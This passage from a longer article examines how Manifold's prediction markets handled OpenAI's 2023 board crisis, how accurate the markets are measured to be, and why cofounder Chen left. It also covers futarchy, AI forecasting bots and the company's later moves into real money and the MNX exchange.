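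Another market on the question had a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers that shared a single payout. If its creator decided that the quarrel over Toner was 90% of the reason and a breakthrough in AI 10%, a share in the first answer would pay Ṁ0.90 and a share in the second Ṁ0.10. Alexander preferred this design because it brought together the scattered bets on one story. But a price of 60% for the quarrel could mean either that traders were 60% sure it was the whole reason or that they were certain it was 60% of the reason. A fixed list also fails if the true reason is one its creator didn't think of, because the payout then goes to "Other". In both markets, traders were predicting what the creator would decide as well as what had happened.

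Newspapers had been reporting the quarrel over Toner since 21 November, so the markets did not discover the story themselves. People close to the board said that Altman had misled directors about one another's views on removing her. A person close to Altman admitted that Altman had been clumsy but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone.

Later accounts suggested that the quarrel was one episode among many. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She testified in 2026 that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former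 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that he had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026).

Toner and Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and had reason to defend the decision, though Sutskever later regretted his part in it. Their testimony came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift away from its non-profit origins. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but its verdict didn't settle why the board had acted. Sutskever was considering Altman's removal by late 2022, before the quarrel over Toner's paper in autumn 2023, so the quarrel may explain the timing but can't have been the original cause. The loose answers about dishonesty and manipulation,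 and the phrase that the market's creator threw out, match the testimony better than the specific answer about Toner does.

Traders did worse on some related questions. Astral Codex Ten described a market where traders leaned against a rumour that OpenAI's board had tried to merge the company with Anthropic. Two years later Drew reported Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic had at first been excited about a possible merger, so there had at least been talks. Seventy-three people had traded in Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board of directors* by the time OpenAI named three new directors besides Altman in March 2024. One user called the market "particularly bad" at predicting them, and another blamed the almost endless list of possible candidates. But traders doubted that Q*, a reported OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics, had anything to do with the firing, and nothing in the testimony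 suggests they were wrong.

### Whether the firing made AI safer

Jonas Vollmer, a Manifold user active in effective altruism, posted the market *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* It was to resolve according to a poll of people Vollmer trusted on the subject. They would judge the whole chain of events that the firing had started, so the question still applied after Altman returned. When a trader asked who these people were, Vollmer suggested surveying people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley.

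Traders who bought YES argued that the crisis had exposed how weak OpenAI's governance was, and that regulators would pay more attention. Those who bought NO pointed to the backlash against effective altruism and thought AI companies would be less willing to put safety advocates on their boards. One trader agreed with an argument about the firing but hesitated because nobody knew whom Vollmer would ask. Another asked whether "AI risk" meant only extinction or also everyday harms, since the two could have moved in opposite directions.

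The price was about 32% at one point and 20% in September 2024, two months before the market was due to close, with 526 traders. Even a perfectly accurate price would have been a forecast of what a small group of safety specialists would think. Nobody can observe how much risk there would have been if the board had kept Altman.

A smaller market has the same difficulty. Traders on Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI* bet on whether a Reddit post got the crisis broadly right. According to the post, the directors had acted shrewdly and got what they wanted. Vollmer thought the account might be right except for the claim that the board had succeeded, and asked whether that meant betting YES or NO. The market's creator replied that it depended on which points were wrong and how. In February 2026, more than two years after the events, the market was still open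 at 26%.

### Chen's defence of OpenAI

On 22 May 2024, seven weeks after leaving Manifold, Chen recorded a debate about OpenAI with Linch Zhang of the grant-maker EA Funds. Chen was introduced as more or less an apologist for the company. They discussed its treatment of employees, its promises and its business model, but not the board's reasons for firing Altman.

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Chen thought critics were making too much of this. He had ticked similar boxes in contract templates at Manifold without much thought, and he believed people with something important to reveal would do so anyway. Zhang replied that the threat to people's shares was unusual, and that someone unsure whether to speak would stay silent. Soon after the recording, the journalist Kelsey Piper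 published more about the agreements, and OpenAI retreated further from them.

Chen wasn't particularly worried about Altman's character either. He doubted stories that Altman was vindictive, and had had similar doubts about stories about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. But he agreed that OpenAI seemed to have broken its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

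Chen and Zhang disagreed most about whether a company should be building AGI for profit. Chen argued that start-ups get more done than governments or universities, and that OpenAI has to listen to its customers. Zhang didn't think a company could be relied on to shut down its main product because of a speculative danger. Chen acknowledged this concern, comparing OpenAI to an oil company that spreads climate disinformation, but he expected regulation and protest to restrain it.

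Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had given up shares worth about 80% of his expected wealth rather than sign the agreement. Chen was following a Manifold market on whether Kokotajlo would get them back, and said that returning them would support his view by suggesting OpenAI was trying to do right by its former staff. Murati's testimony two years later fits Zhang's side of the argument better. She had worked closely with Altman, and she detailed her serious complaints about his honesty when lawyers questioned her under oath.

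## How accurate Manifold has been, and why Chen left

The markets on AGI and OpenAI's board are a tiny fraction of Manifold's questions. Users and researchers have compared large numbers of Manifold's prices with what happened to judge how accurate they are in general.

### Calibration and Brier scores

Manifold publishes a calibration page, which groups past prices by level and shows how often the events at each level happened. On a well-calibrated site, events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is a fairly low bar, because a site that put 30% on every question would be perfectly calibrated and useless if 30% of them resolved YES. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is a harder test. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and the useless site scores 0.21.

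*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found that prices were biased towards YES. On average they were about 8 percentage points too high early in a market's life, about 6 points halfway through and 1 point near resolution. A site can therefore look very accurate if its prices are measured only in the last few days, when the news has already settled most questions. The analysis recommends assuming that a probability is too high when resolution is far away, but subtracting 8 points from every price would not work, because a 5% chance would become minus 3%.

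Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If an event has a true chance p and the market prices it at q, the expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)². Only the second term comes from the market's error. A market that correctly prices coin tosses at 50% scores 0.25, while one that wrongly prices events with a 90% chance at 80% has a better expected score of 0.10.

This may explain an odd result in the LessWrong analysis. Early on and at the halfway point, the most heavily traded markets scored worse than markets with about Ṁ10,000 of trading. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 suggested that the biggest markets are on things like elections and the football World Cup, which are hard for anyone to predict.

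*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared on both sites, so differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. If the Metaculus forecasts had been exactly right, the difference of 0.023 would mean that Manifold's prices were typically off by about 15 percentage points, the square root of 0.023.

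One of Manifold's defenders replied that the comparison was made early in the site's life, when some of these markets had fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on the average question. The defender warned against comparing the two sites' overall scores, since Metaculus selects its questions carefully and Manifold has thousands of neglected questions that anyone could have posted.

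More traders might not have closed the gap, since the study found no clear sign that Manifold did better on questions with more forecasts.

### Play money against real money

Manifold has claimed in its FAQ that it beat every other prediction market in the 2022 US midterm elections and did about as well as FiveThirtyEight, a site that built forecasts largely from polls. Elections held on one night are a weaker test than the same number of unrelated events, because when polls underestimate a party in one state, they often do so in others. A site that leans toward that party can win dozens of comparisons through one piece of luck.

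Before the 2024 presidential election, a user opened the market *Will Manifold be more accurate than Polymarket in forecasting the 2024 election?* and tracked both sites in a spreadsheet. The method was rough because the user mostly estimated each site's average price over 24 hours by eye. In January 2025 Stephen Grugett, by then Manifold's chief executive, told investors that Polymarket, Kalshi and a third real-money site had "undeniably performed well", but he made no such claim for Manifold's own forecasts.

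The presidential result alone couldn't show which site was better. A site that gave the winner a 60% chance would score 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a site that gave 50%. But if the election was a coin toss, the first site's forecast was off by ten points and still had an even chance of getting the better score.

An undergraduate planned a more careful test for a thesis, comparing prices one week before resolution on at least 150 pairs of questions with identical criteria on Manifold and Polymarket. In *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, Manifold's traders at one point gave a 44% chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate. Hypermind (2026), which runs another play-money market, reported that its market matched Polymarket and Kalshi on both Brier score and calibration. Hypermind has an interest in that result, but it is some evidence that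 a well-designed market can be accurate without real money.

One weakness of Manifold's play money, called mana, was that users could get it in ways that had nothing to do with accuracy. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by a user who had visited the site about 400 days in a row, called the site valuable mainly as "a weird form of social media". One complaint was that it rewarded people for asking engaging questions, which are often not useful. If popular users have a lot of mana, their opinions move prices more than their forecasting records justify.

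James Grugett answered that the company had recently cut these bonuses. He also pointed to a forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander, where Manifold placed in the 99.5th percentile for 2022, though it did worse the next year. He thought large markets could become the most accurate forecasting method, because anyone who found a bias could profit by correcting it.

Traders have little reason to correct some biases, though. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes how hard it is for Manifold's prices to get close to 100%, even on near-certainties. As with the extinction markets, the profit is too small to justify tying up mana. Users tried to fix this with structured loans, which led to a play-money crash similar to the 2008 financial crash.

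### What the scores mean for AI questions

None of these figures covers AI questions alone, so Manifold's AI markets could be much more or less accurate than its average. In a newsletter listed on Reletter, the former Manifold executives behind a newer exchange, MNX, advertised that Manifold had priced in an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is weak evidence because it is a single success that they picked afterwards, and a critic could pick the LK-99 market instead.

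Scoring every finished AI market would be better, but the sample would be skewed. A market on whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve YES as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve NO until 2030. Suppose traders price ten such markets at 40%, and four of the events happen, all by 2026. The traders were right on average, but somebody who scored the finished markets in 2026 would find four markets priced at 40% that all resolved YES, and would conclude that the prices were far too low.

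The finished markets are also mostly about product launches, appointments and test results, so a good record on those wouldn't show how far to trust a price of 29% for AGI before 2029.

### Why Chen left

When Chen left, he wrote in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* that prediction markets felt "insufficiently powerful", meaning that even good prices did little to help people decide what to do. He didn't complain about their accuracy. His main evidence was that Manifold's own team had not managed to use its markets to make decisions. He thought the company had found a good niche as "a fun game to bet on the news", but not the one he wanted.

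He had other reasons too. The site had achieved its original aim of letting anyone create a market, and further work felt like making small adjustments. For about a year the company had prioritized gaining daily users and raising another round of investment, which he found uninspiring, and it bothered him that the work could get people addicted. He also felt less at home among the users because fewer of them cared how markets work.

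AI made Manifold's prospects look worse to Chen. He had planned to build a technology giant, get rich and give the money away. After ChatGPT came out, his most talented friends moved to other work, while the company's plans stayed the same. He no longer thought there was time to build something the size of Reddit before AI changed everything. He gave back the shares he hadn't yet earned and offered to keep advising the company. He wrote his farewell post as a market that would resolve according to how he felt two years later, in April 2026.

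Other organisations had also struggled to use prediction markets. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) lists internal trials at Google, Microsoft, the CIA and elsewhere, with mixed results. All the trials were small, and optimists have long hoped that more bettors would make such markets accurate enough to be useful. Manifold's staff had a large crowd of keen traders for free and still didn't rely on them, so a shortage of bettors can't fully explain the struggle.

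### How much one percentage can tell

Chen's central objection was that yes-or-no markets "do not provide enough bits of information to steer by". A bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no question with probability p has −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of uncertainty, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90%. A market that moves from 50% to 90% therefore removes only about half a bit, and one that moves from 50% to 60% removes 0.03 bits.

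A company with five separate yes-or-no choices to make about a product has 32 possible plans, and picking one takes 5 bits of information. Even if every market moved from 50% to 90% and none of the questions overlapped, the company would need nine or ten markets. Someone would have to word each question so that a judge could settle it, and attract traders to it.

But counting bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Suppose a project would earn $1 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed, and the company thinks the chance of success is 50%, so it expects to gain nothing by going ahead. If a reliable market is equally likely to put the chance at 90% or 10%, the company can go ahead only at 90%, where it expects to make $800,000. Before seeing the price, it should therefore value the market at $400,000, although the market will remove only about half a bit of uncertainty. Moving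 from 90% to 99% would remove almost 0.4 bits more but be worth nothing, because the company would go ahead either way.

Chen's argument is therefore strongest when people don't yet know which question matters. A start-up deciding what to build next may have dozens of possible products and no list of the reasons each might fail, so much of the work is finding the one uncertainty that would change the decision.

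Numeric markets, which Manifold released in March 2025, provide more information per question. A market that divides next year's revenue into eight equally likely ranges starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If trading narrows the answer to two equally likely ranges, it removes 2 bits, about four times as much as the yes-or-no market. Traders still learn nothing about why revenue will be high or low, which is part of the nuance that Chen found missing.

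### Conditional markets and futarchy

James Grugett's early suggestion of a market for each option relies on conditional markets, where the site refunds bets on the options that nobody chooses. In *Which job should I accept?*, a user with two job offers asked traders to predict how each would turn out. The questions included whether the user would approve of the decision after six months and after four years, how large the first full year's bonus would be, and whether the job would end on bad terms. Several questions about one of the jobs resolved N/A, so the traders who had researched them made nothing.

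A more serious problem is that the prices may not measure the effect of the choice. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. One market predicts the share price if the board fires him, and the other predicts it if he stays. Suppose firing him would always add $20 to the share price, but the board will do it only if it discovers a scandal. If he stayed, the shares would be worth $200 with a scandal and $300 without one. The correct market prices are then $220 if he is fired and $300 if he stays. A board that followed the higher price would keep him, even though firing him would raise the share price.

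The traders haven't made a mistake. They were asked what the world would look like if the board fired Musk, and in that case there would probably have been a scandal. The distortion would disappear if the board decided at random whether to fire him, but few boards would agree to that. It would also shrink if traders knew everything the board knew.

Futarchy would use such markets to run a government, so it has the same problem. Manifold's newsletter, Above The Fold (2025), announced experiments with futarchy in September 2025. The post, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, explained that voters would still choose the goals and asked how someone might break the system.

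*Governing Ourselves*, a user's proposal, would have put Manifold itself under futarchy. Other users had worried that an ordinary government for the site would end up run by rich, long-time members. Under the proposal, users would agree on aims, such as fair resolutions for subjective markets, and traders would then bet on which rules would achieve them. Its example of a subjective market was one on whether AI would be friendly in 2026, with no criteria for resolving it. But to settle the bets on rules, somebody would have to judge whether resolutions had become fairer, which is about as hard as judging whether AI is friendly.

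### AI forecasters

Chen also predicted in his farewell post that AIs would probably do most of the betting and forecasting. By July 2026 they were forecasting almost as well as the best humans. Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the first two places in that spring's Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. He estimated from Metaculus's data that the best bots scored about 31 points and the top professionals 36. Bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months.

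Chen's prediction was about who does most of the forecasting, so the bots' speed matters as much as their skill. A skilled human might need hours to find and research one mispriced market, while a bot can bet on hundreds every week. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to do it again, partly because similar bots were now competing for the same money.

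The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Their view allows for bots matching the best humans, but a clear lead for the bots would count against it. Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year or two.

Stephen Grugett thought AI forecasters would be good for prediction markets. In his January 2025 letter, he told investors that cheap AI agents would make it easier to open markets and price them well, and that Manifold could run as a "human-agnostic business" where AIs made all the trades. But people may not need a market if they can ask a good AI forecaster directly. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within five minutes and for $8, it gave him a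 7% chance, an explanation and 212 sources. He could also ask such a system what a decision would cause, which would avoid the trouble with conditional markets.

That deals with much of what Chen disliked about yes-or-no questions, but only for people who trust the answer. When Alexander asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. He didn't change his mind, because he thought the question was too different from the ones these systems had been shown to answer well. He added that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, people with exceptional records on general questions.

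### Manifold after Chen

The company tried real money after Chen left. In September 2024 it introduced sweepcash, a second currency with which users could win cash prizes. The presidential election brought a surge of visitors, and monthly sales of mana rose from $10,000 to $150,000. Stephen Grugett then planned a mass-market app for betting on sports, entertainment and news, which he called the "sportsbook for everything".

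Two months later he gave up the plan, and sweepcash ended on 28 March 2025. Manifold told investors that the new US administration had loosened the rules on prediction markets, which removed the legal advantage of sweepstakes and favoured established rivals such as Kalshi. Fewer people had used sweepcash than the company expected, and it had made the site confusing. Grugett now wanted to make Manifold the leading site for AI forecasting, and to earn money by selling job advertisements and tournament sponsorships to technology and finance firms. The team had shrunk to three people.

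In autumn 2025 he and Ian Philips, another Manifold executive, founded MNX, a real-money exchange for bets on AI companies, the price of computing power and AI benchmarks. Digital Today reported that MNX raised $6.4 million. In October 2026 MNX launched contracts on what OpenAI, Anthropic and other private AI companies will be worth at the end of 2027. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) reported that MNX may set the final price itself if there is no public valuation.

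Manifold still operates, but Chen wrote in October 2026 that all three founders had left. He estimated his shares might be worth $1 million to $2 million on paper, but thought their true value was much lower, partly because the founders had gone.

Chen still looks at market prices when he funds projects, but doesn't rely on them. In a comment on Manifund, he recommended $1,500 for an attempt to build a company that an AI could run. He mentioned that traders on Kalshi put the chance of a relevant Delaware law passing before July 2027 at 20%, but added that the market seemed thin. When he wanted other people's views on a disputed decision at Manifund, he ran a poll on Manifold.

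In late 2026, Chen gave his own estimates of whether AI development will slow down or pause, a question that matters much more to his work. He guessed a 50% chance that the labs would slow down on their own within six months, and a 30% chance each that California's legislature and the federal government would act within ten months. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 75%, in the middle of the 60% to 90% he had given for a slowdown within a year. He said he hadn't thought about the separate figures for very long.
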